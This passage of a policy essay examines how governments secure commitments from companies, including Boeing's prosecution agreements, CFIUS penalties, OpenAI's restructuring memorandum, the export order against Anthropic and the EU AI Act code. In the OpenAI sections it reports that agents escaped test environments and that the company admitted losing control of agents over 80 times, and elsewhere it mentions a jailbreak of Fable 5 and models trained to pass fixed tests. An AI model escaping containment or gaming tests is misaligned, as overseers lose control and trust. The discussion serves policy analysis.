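Historians disagree about how much the letter achieved. Mueller calls it a brief pause on the road to a regulated monopoly. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, think it worked better than its reputation suggests, because purchases stayed low for three years and independents still had about 45% of the market when AT&T signed. They put more of the blame for the monopoly on Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who ran the telephones for a year during the First World War and encouraged mergers.

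The figures partly support both readings. Purchases collapsed in 1913, before Kingsbury wrote his letter, because the previous attorney general had asked AT&T to hold off and it had agreed. The letter then kept them low. In 1917 AT&T bought almost 13 telephones for each one it sold, which doesn't look much like an equal swap, though the totals include companies that didn't compete with Bell, which the ban never covered. Sales matched purchases only in 1918 and 1919.

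Others besides AT&T wanted the ban loosened. Janson and Yoo report that a committee of independents proposed the swaps in 1915, since many of them wanted to sell or to stop competing, and customers were tired of paying for two telephones. Nobody with a right to object wanted to do so. The case in the Pacific Northwest had ended in a court decree, so when AT&T wanted to buy a competitor in Spokane in 1914, a judge had to modify the decree. Elsewhere the attorney general's office only had to signal that it wouldn't object.

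Congress ended the ban in 1921 and gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power over telephone mergers. By 1934 the commission had approved 271 of the 274 mergers it considered. By 1939 AT&T held 83% of American telephones and 98% of long-distance wire, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai*, concludes from this that the letter was "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and that regulators should beware of companies that offer commitments. AT&T knew its business far better than the government did and wrote the terms to suit itself. That is a fair warning about the Accord, which one of its signers drafted. But Pai preferred competition without government management, and in 1913 a letter that prevented mergers for three years did more for competition than no letter would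 have. The government could have asked for a court decree covering the whole country, which would at least have made each change public.

### Boeing, 2021 to 2025

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the plane's nose down. Prosecutors found that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the software and that, as a result, pilots' manuals and training left it out.

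On January 7, 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case for three years. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, while $1.77 billion would go to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Boeing also promised to improve its program for preventing and detecting fraud.

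Prosecutors did not require an outside monitor to check this, reasoning that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not taken part. Instead, they accepted quarterly meetings with Boeing and yearly reports from the company. The families, who learned about the agreement after it was signed, asked Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas to intervene. He ruled that their relatives were crime victims under the law but that he had no power to change the agreement.

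On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. In May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate anti-fraud program throughout the company. The missing bolts were not the breach it alleged. Boeing said it had honored the terms. The dispute never went to a hearing, because the agreement left the decision to prosecutors.

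Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, pay a second $243.6 million fine, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor for three years. In December, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea. He objected that the court would have almost no role in choosing or supervising the monitor, and that the Justice Department intended to consider diversity when choosing one.

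By then Trump had won the election, and in May 2025 the new administration's prosecutors gave up the guilty plea. Under a non-prosecution agreement, Boeing would pay the second penalty, add $444.5 million for the families and still spend the $455 million. It would hire its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers, but that he could not keep the case open just because he disagreed with prosecutors.

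Boeing paid a second penalty for the breach, and the families received more money. But the penalty was less than half a percent of Boeing's 2024 revenue, and the company was not convicted, even though it had admitted the facts and broken its agreement. The promise to run an adequate program was vague enough that Boeing could say it had kept it, and nobody outside the company was in a position to find the problem before the panel came off. Prosecutors could revive a criminal charge, a stronger threat than any signer of the Accord faces, but they still settled again after a change of government.

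### How often companies offend again

In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the Justice Department before. Boeing promised the Federal Aviation Administration in 2015 that it would improve its quality systems, and in 2021 it owed $5.4 million for falling short. Facebook also came under a second FTC order after an earlier one.

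In *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021), Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin found that repeat offending by public companies was increasing. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines in proportion to their revenue and market value. Large companies have more employees and attract more investigators, so some of them would have more violations even if they were equally careful, but their size is a weaker excuse for the smaller fines.

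These figures can't show whether the agreements work, since nobody knows how the same companies would have behaved after a conviction. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether deferred prosecutions improved corporate conduct. Companies may also keep many agreements without anyone noticing. The evidence does suggest that signing an agreement doesn't reliably make a large company law-abiding, so agreements have to rely heavily on checks and penalties to secure compliance.

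### The state suits against OpenAI

OpenAI could soon face a negotiation of this kind. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue it. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order restricting, among other things, the data the company collects from children under 13. Days later, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

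Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe when it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide and violence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated and share the same lawyers but filed separately. The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Texas sued later that month under its own deceptive-practices law. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

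No settlement had been reached by early December. One seems likely eventually, because many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled in August for $18 billion (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But OpenAI has limited incentive to settle with eight states alone, since it would still face Florida, Texas, private plaintiffs and the wider investigation. It would probably be willing to promise much more in a deal that most states joined.

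The complaints will influence what a settlement can cover. A federal consent decree can go further than anything a judge could order after a trial, but it has to stay within the general scope of the case. State courts have their own rules, but attorneys general who want terms on dangerous capabilities would be wise to include those capabilities in their complaints. They have begun to do so. The headline of Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) refers to one such allegation, although the suits mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users.

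If OpenAI promised to maintain "reasonable safeguards for vulnerable users", the states would face the same problem as in the Boeing and LabMD cases. A better promise would be to run an agreed set of test conversations about suicide on every new model, send the results to a reviewer 14 days before release, and pay each state $100,000 for each day the results are late. OpenAI could fairly object that a fixed test becomes outdated, and a company can also train a model to pass it. The agreement could therefore let the reviewer replace the test conversations every year without the parties having to renegotiate the rest.

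OpenAI would pay the reviewer, as health care companies pay theirs, but the states should approve the reviewer and receive the reports when the company does. The reviewer should also be able to choose what to examine, because Facebook's assessor missed the Cambridge Analytica problem.

Attorneys general leave office, and their successors may be friendlier to the company. An informal assurance to the current ones would have the same weakness as Roosevelt's understandings. If OpenAI instead accepted a court judgment in each of the eight states, it could not relax the terms everywhere unless eight judges agreed. A new attorney general could still decline to enforce one state's judgment, but the other states could enforce theirs. However, eight courts might interpret the same words differently, and OpenAI would no doubt raise this in the negotiations.

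A state would find it hard to carry out a threat to exclude ChatGPT, for the same reason that protected Pfizer. Daily penalties are a more believable threat, and $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year for each state. The states could also keep the right to revive their original claims if OpenAI missed several deadlines, with its admissions as evidence. The settlement would still bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could release the same kind of model without the test or the reviewer until a state sued them too.

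## Approvals granted on conditions: mergers, restructurings, export licences and contracts

Officials who can refuse something a developer wants can instead grant it on conditions. The developer may want to merge, take foreign money, change its legal form, sell abroad or win a defense contract. Unlike a settlement, a conditional approval does not require the government to first find a company that has probably broken the law.

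A firm will usually concede more for an approval than it would to prevent a law. In the bargaining model, a 30% chance of a rule that would cost the firm $100 million justified only $30 million of promises. A firm that needs permission for a merger worth $100 million to it, and expects a refusal to stand, should accept terms that cost almost $100 million. A government gets much less when its power to refuse is doubtful. If the firm thinks it has a 60% chance of overturning a refusal in court, it should accept terms that cost at most about $40 million, plus whatever it would lose by waiting for the judgment.

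How long the government keeps its leverage depends on the kind of permission. An exporter needs its licence for as long as it exports, so the government can always threaten to withdraw it. Companies use a merger approval once. Two years later, they have combined their computer systems and laid off duplicate staff, and splitting them up would also hurt their customers. For such approvals, the government needs a smaller penalty that companies believe it would impose.

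### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has the most developed system of conditional approvals. According to the law firm Hunton, this interagency body has authority over certain foreign investments in American businesses that may pose national security risks. Its authority comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the same 1950 law that offers only a weak basis for compulsory AI testing.

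The process has four steps:

1. The buyer and the American company file a description of their deal. Some deals require a filing, but most filings are voluntary.
2. The committee has 45 days to review the deal and can take another 45 to investigate.
3. If it finds a risk, it can negotiate a national security agreement or impose conditions. If no terms would be enough, the president can block the deal.
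4. A deal that the committee clears gets "safe harbor", which means the government will not normally reopen it.

Companies file voluntarily because of the safe harbor. Without it, the president can order the buyer to sell years after the deal closes.

A national security agreement might allow only American citizens to handle certain data, or require a security director whom the government has approved. Some also require an outside monitor, paid by the company and acceptable to the government. Staff at the committee's member agencies check compliance. A breach violates federal law, and the government can fine the company for it.

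T-Mobile signed one of these agreements in 2018, while seeking approval to merge with Sprint, because the combined company would have a foreign owner. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and was slow to report some incidents. The two sides settled on a $60 million penalty in 2024. TechRadar's *T-Mobile fined $60 million over unauthorized data access* reports that T-Mobile blamed technical problems in combining the two networks, and it gives the price of Sprint as $23 billion. The penalty was about a quarter of 1% of that price and came three years after the violations ended.

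The committee's published list contains nine penalties, which add up to about $91 million.

| Year | What the company did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Repeatedly failed to set security policies and file adequate reports | $1 million |
| 2019 | Failed to restrict and monitor access to protected data | $750,000 |
| 2023 | Missed a deadline to end a foreign buyer's ownership (two separate cases) | $100,000 and $200,000 |
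| 2023 | Twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website | $990,000 |
| 2024 | Filed forged documents and other false statements | $1.25 million |
| 2024 | Lost all its independent directors when the majority shareholders removed them | $8.5 million |
| 2024 | Failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary | $18 million, and the foreign buyer had to give up its stake |
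| 2024 | Failed to protect data and report incidents promptly (T-Mobile) | $60 million |

The $8.5 million case is the most relevant to AI. The agreement gave oversight duties to a security director and a board committee, and removing the independent directors left the security director's post vacant and the committee defunct. The Accord's signers have also promised to report to independent board committees, but a signer that dismissed its committee's members would owe no penalty.

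Fines of this size would not deter a large company by themselves. The committee can also revoke the safe harbor and review the deal again, or require the company to file its future deals for up to five years, which a company that makes regular acquisitions has good reason to avoid. For small, accidental breaches, the committee may just send a letter recording the violation, which can count against the company if it offends again. Officials therefore have options between doing nothing and undoing the merger.

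The main limit for frontier developers is that the committee can address only risks that come from the foreign investor. If a foreign state's investment fund bought a large stake in a developer, an agreement could control who has access to the model weights and have a monitor check compliance, but it could not require the developer to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. A developer with only American investors would never have to deal with the committee.

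### OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2026

Two state attorneys general came much closer to securing general safety terms when OpenAI wanted to change its legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control.

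Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit everyone. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Either could have sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring, although the restructuring did not require a license from them. A long delay would have put funding at risk, because the Japanese investor SoftBank had reserved the right to shrink a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

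Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened. It proposed a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and kept the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main safety terms are:

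- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
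- Within a year, at least one other director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Senior company managers will be available to meet the California attorney general's staff every quarter.

These terms are much stronger than the Accord's, because this committee can stop a release. But the committee is not required to use that power, so OpenAI does not break the agreement if the committee never does. OpenAI can also change the committee's authority, as long as it gives the attorney general advance notice. The attorney general cannot veto a change in the company's control, its mission or the nonprofit's voting rights. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of these changes, which gives the attorney general time to prepare a lawsuit.

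In the agreement, OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California, a term that has little to do with safety or charity. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this promise among the concessions his office had won. Officials who can refuse an approval may be tempted to ask for terms unrelated to their main concerns.

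Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the memorandum, so members of the public can't sue to enforce it. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the text contains no penalty. The attorney general could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He could also argue that his decision not to object to the restructuring no longer stands, because he made it on the condition that OpenAI's information was complete. The second threat is hard to believe, because investors have bought shares relying on the restructuring. The nonprofit's own stake is also worth close to $200 billion, so undoing the restructuring would harm the charity he is supposed to protect.

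The memorandum should survive an election, since it ends only if both sides agree in writing. But a new attorney general could agree to end it or decline to enforce it.

There is some evidence that the terms work. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked the company to delay two models and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but found no public sign that the committee, whose members work part time, has its own staff. OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the committee may veto.

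OpenAI met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks early by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review, gives little credit for this because it counts only two such directors on a board of eleven. The other nine also sit on the company's board, where they are supposed to disregard shareholders' interests on safety matters. That is a demanding requirement, and nobody outside the boardroom can check whether they meet it.

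The agreement did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew that OpenAI's agents had previously escaped their test environments. Bonta's office opened an investigation, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information in early October.

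On November 16 he sued. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that every major AI lab has had the same problem and that OpenAI has published detailed reports on it.

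Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community, rather than for breach of the memorandum. He may have preferred these laws because the memorandum has no penalty and deals mainly with who makes OpenAI's safety decisions, not how well OpenAI has to test. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. The total would be far larger if the judge counted a violation for each customer who saw a misleading statement, but a court order changing OpenAI's practices probably matters more to the state than the money.

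OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public may give Bonta another chance to bargain. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI has asked him to revisit the agreement before the sale. One of its members, quoted by the Economic Security Project, calls the unresolved questions a "potential liability" for OpenAI's investors. This seems right, since investors dislike legal uncertainty. OpenAI might accept firmer terms, including a penalty, in return for a clear assurance that the state will not challenge the restructuring.

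### The export order against Anthropic

The federal government made its most forceful use of a permission in June 2026, just after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards for public use. Mythos 5 itself, which is very good at finding security flaws in software, was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic would need a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, according to Bloomberg, which obtained the letter. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on technology that a rival's military could use for intelligence. He did not explain why these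 models needed restricting.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It had no way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Export law lets the Commerce Department impose a license requirement by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule or holding a hearing. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, which leaves them mainly constitutional claims.

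The people involved disagree about the reasons:

- **The administration.** A senior official told Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had responded recklessly to concerns about Fable 5 and damaged the government's trust.
- **The company.** Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor flaws that were already known, and it believed that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence.
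- **The press.** Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the source of the jailbreak report. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Jassy's concerns were about frontier models in general.

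These accounts can mostly be true together. Amazon could have found a jailbreak, told Anthropic and then told the government, which disliked Anthropic's answer. The main disagreement is about how serious the jailbreak was. The government says it gave Fable users the abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic says it gave them nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. A published CAISI test comparing Fable with other models on the same code would have done much to settle this. Amazon is not neutral either, because it invests in Anthropic, hosts its models and builds its own.

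Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials the following Monday. On June 26, the department agreed to let certain trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, it removed the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The Indian Express (2026) quotes what Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

1. Proactively detect and address security risks in the models.
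2. "Work diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models.
3. Inform the government of any malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to a New York Times article in Deccan Herald.

Anthropic also made changes that outsiders can check more easily. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that new filters now block Amazon's technique in most cases and send the user to a weaker model. Anthropic admits the filters will also block harmless requests more often. It offered the government wider early access to models that could affect national security, and it is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak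 is.

The undertakings make a poor contract, because the letter set no dates and it would be hard to prove that Anthropic had failed to work diligently. But the government doesn't have to prove anything. If officials think Anthropic has broken its word, they can send another letter, which the company knows would hurt it. The promise about future models is also unusually valuable to the government, which can use a dispute over two products to influence products that don't exist yet.

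The right to reconsider isn't tied to a breach, so Anthropic could keep every promise and still lose its models because "circumstances" had changed. That weakens its reason to keep these promises.

### The first customers for GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, the government got a similar result from OpenAI without issuing one. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, report that the company agreed to let the administration screen the first users of GPT-5.6.

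OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", and Sam Altman said he did not like the government choosing customers. Executive Order 14409, signed that month, rules out compulsory licensing, but an AI company that had just watched Anthropic lose two products didn't need to see a legal basis before complying. The administration also pressed Meta, then the only major American developer without a testing agreement, to begin submitting its models.

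OpenAI could argue with the White House, but a hospital or software company that wanted GPT-5.6 and was not on the list of first users had no published criteria to meet and no obvious office to appeal to. Officials who choose the first users of a powerful tool also decide which companies get a head start on their competitors, and they could easily favor their friends. A limited first release has a decent safety case, because companies that protect important networks can use the model to find flaws before attackers have it. But the developer could choose the first users itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or the government could publish its criteria.

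### Buying power and the Pentagon

A government can also attach conditions to its own purchases. A purchase is the easiest approval to withhold because a government doesn't need a statute to refuse a product. In the most important AI case, however, the government wanted fewer safeguards.

The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government refused any restrictions.

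On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. But it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

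The ban on subcontracting made the designation so powerful. If the Pentagon only stops buying a product, the seller loses one customer, but if it also tells its contractors not to use the product in their work for it, the seller may lose much of the defense industry. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this argument to the appeals court in May. He said that the department could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, and that the law required it to try less intrusive measures first.

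Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains. The other case went to a trial court in San Francisco. The results so far conflict:

| 2026 | San Francisco trial court | Washington appeals court |
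|---|---|---|
| **March and April** | Judge Rita Lin blocks the government's actions while the case continues | The judges refuse to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict |
| **August and September** | The court rules that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and gave it no fair hearing | The judges uphold the designation, 2 to 1 |

Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

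The San Francisco court doubted that the department feared sabotage. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and the government was discussing working with the company on Mythos. Free-speech limits on this kind of pressure also apply to other agreements, but after the appeals court's ruling, future administrations have reason to expect wide latitude if they describe a contract dispute as a security risk.

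Despite this pressure, Anthropic gave up the contracts and went to court instead of accepting the terms. It has many private customers, some of whom may like a supplier that refuses such work. A smaller developer that depended on defense contracts would probably have signed.

The government could use the same purchasing power to promote safety by buying only from developers that hire an independent auditor and publish the results. This would turn the Accord's vaguest promises into contract terms that courts could enforce, and developers that refused would lose sales. The rule would not bind developers that chose not to sell to the government, and, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows, the government's demands can change with the people in charge.

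### Speed against fairness

The export order took effect within hours, whereas the FTC took almost eight years to fine Facebook and Bonta took four months to sue OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. If Fable 5 had given criminals the abilities of Mythos, speed would have mattered most, because an attacker needs only a few days. Within 18 days, Anthropic had also changed its safeguards and promised earlier access to future models. The White House had been asking for such access since the spring but had got it only on developers' terms.

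But the government acted without a standard. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the same test to every developer. The argument is self-interested but hard to rebut, since no developer has yet built a model that nobody can jailbreak. When the restrictions ended, officials were still writing a framework for how companies should submit models and what requirements they would have to meet. Without such a framework, a developer that wants to comply has to guess what is required.

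A standard would also make it easier to judge whether the government treats companies equally. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The government had been fighting Anthropic in court for three months by then, so a political motive is easy to suspect, though nobody has proved one. There may have been a good reason to treat the two differently. Mythos was widely considered the stronger model for hacking, so a hole in Fable's safeguards could have exposed more. The government could have shown this by testing both.

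The dispute also harmed users. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access without warning on a Friday evening. The partners using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software lost access for about two weeks, even though the order was meant to improve security.

The order was also poorly suited to the danger, because export law controls which foreigners get a technology. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have legally kept using the jailbreak while a British bank lost its access. The order also locked Anthropic's foreign engineers out of the model, when they might have helped to fix the flaw.

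CFIUS has shown that officials can handle security cases with more care. A company accused of breaking a national security agreement receives notice of the proposed penalty and can respond, and the committee publishes the factors that make a breach more or less serious. In 2014, in a case brought by the Chinese-owned company Ralls, the appeals court in Washington ruled that even the president must give a company the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer before taking away property it has acquired. The Commerce Department could have given Anthropic the jailbreak report and 72 hours to block the jailbreak, then required a license if it failed. The administration would probably reply that Anthropic had already had its chance and handled it recklessly. Outsiders can't judge that claim without the correspondence between them.

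## Voluntary codes with a law behind them

The European Union's steps with frontier developers came in a different order from the Commerce Department's. Its AI Act became law in 2024, a voluntary code on how to comply followed in July 2025, and the power to fine developers took effect in August 2026. Developers that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act.

Under this design, a firm chooses between two ways of meeting a duty it already has. If it signs the code, it follows an agreed text, and the regulator mostly checks that it does. If it doesn't sign, it has to satisfy the statute by its own methods and show that they work. The statute solves two problems in the bargaining model. A firm gains little by refusing to sign while its rivals do, because the law binds it anyway. The threat also doesn't fade after signing, because the law is already in place.

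A voluntary code can't require much more than the law does, or developers won't sign it. Suppose following the code would cost a developer €40 million a year, while complying with the law by its own methods would cost €30 million, plus €5 million to explain those methods to the regulator. The developer won't sign. If answering the regulator's questions would cost €15 million instead, the developer will sign. The regulator can therefore attract signers by questioning non-signers more closely.

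### The EU code and its signers

The AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act as passed presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

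These duties are broad, and the code supplies the detail. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts wrote it. They consulted developers, who had a reason to cooperate. The Commission could impose common rules on everyone if the code wasn't ready by August 2, 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the one on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Under the safety chapter, a signer writes a safety framework, much as the Seoul signers promised to do, and sends it to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules. It must also send the office a report on each new model.

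*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are small companies for which the safety chapter probably has little relevance. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, who complained of legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". If he is right that the code goes beyond the Act, Meta can save money by not signing, since it has to do only what the Act requires.

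| | Signs the code | Doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty under the Act** | Applies in full | Applies in full |
| **Way of showing compliance** | Following the code | Other adequate means, reported to the AI Office |
| **What the AI Office looks at** | Mainly whether the company follows the code | The company's own measures, probably with more requests for information and model access |
| **If the Commission fines it** | Commitments under the code can reduce the fine | No such credit |
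| **Changing its mind** | Can withdraw at any time | Can sign at any time |

The European Commission suggests that companies outside the code submit a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the code's. Meta, which rejected the code, may therefore have to justify its measures against it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that signs only some chapters, as xAI did, loses the easier way to show compliance for the rest.

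Signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies. European law gives that presumption to companies that follow a harmonized standard, a formal technical standard that the Commission has requested and published. No such standard exists yet for these models, and the code is a temporary substitute. The Commission can give the code "general validity" across the EU, but it is unclear whether companies that haven't signed could then still comply in other ways.

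### Breaking the code and breaking the law

A signer that breaks the code has not automatically broken the law. The European Commission's *Article 101* does not list breaking a commitment in the code among the grounds for a fine, which are infringing the Act, ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, refusing access to a model, and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested.

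For example, the code gives signers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while the Act requires a report "without undue delay". A signer that reports on the seventh day has broken the code, but to fine it, the Commission would have to establish that seven days was an undue delay. The Commission would no doubt cite the five-day limit, and the signer would find it awkward to argue that a deadline it had accepted was unreasonable. Meta, which did not sign the code, could argue that more easily.

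Whether the AI Act requires outside testing is less clear. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Act's operative text requires evaluations but doesn't specify that outsiders must do them. The code does commit signers to using outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A company that hadn't signed could reasonably dispute her reading.

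A promise can become binding later, during an investigation. A developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission makes them legally binding and takes no further action. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure to the settlements companies reach in EU competition cases. The procedure also resembles Boeing's deferred prosecution, except that the Commission doesn't need the developer to admit anything first.

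### What the Commission can do since August 2026

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues." If these fail, the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases have the model withdrawn from the market.

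*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out these powers in unusual detail. Evaluators can get the model's weights, its source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, whereas CAISI has none of these powers.

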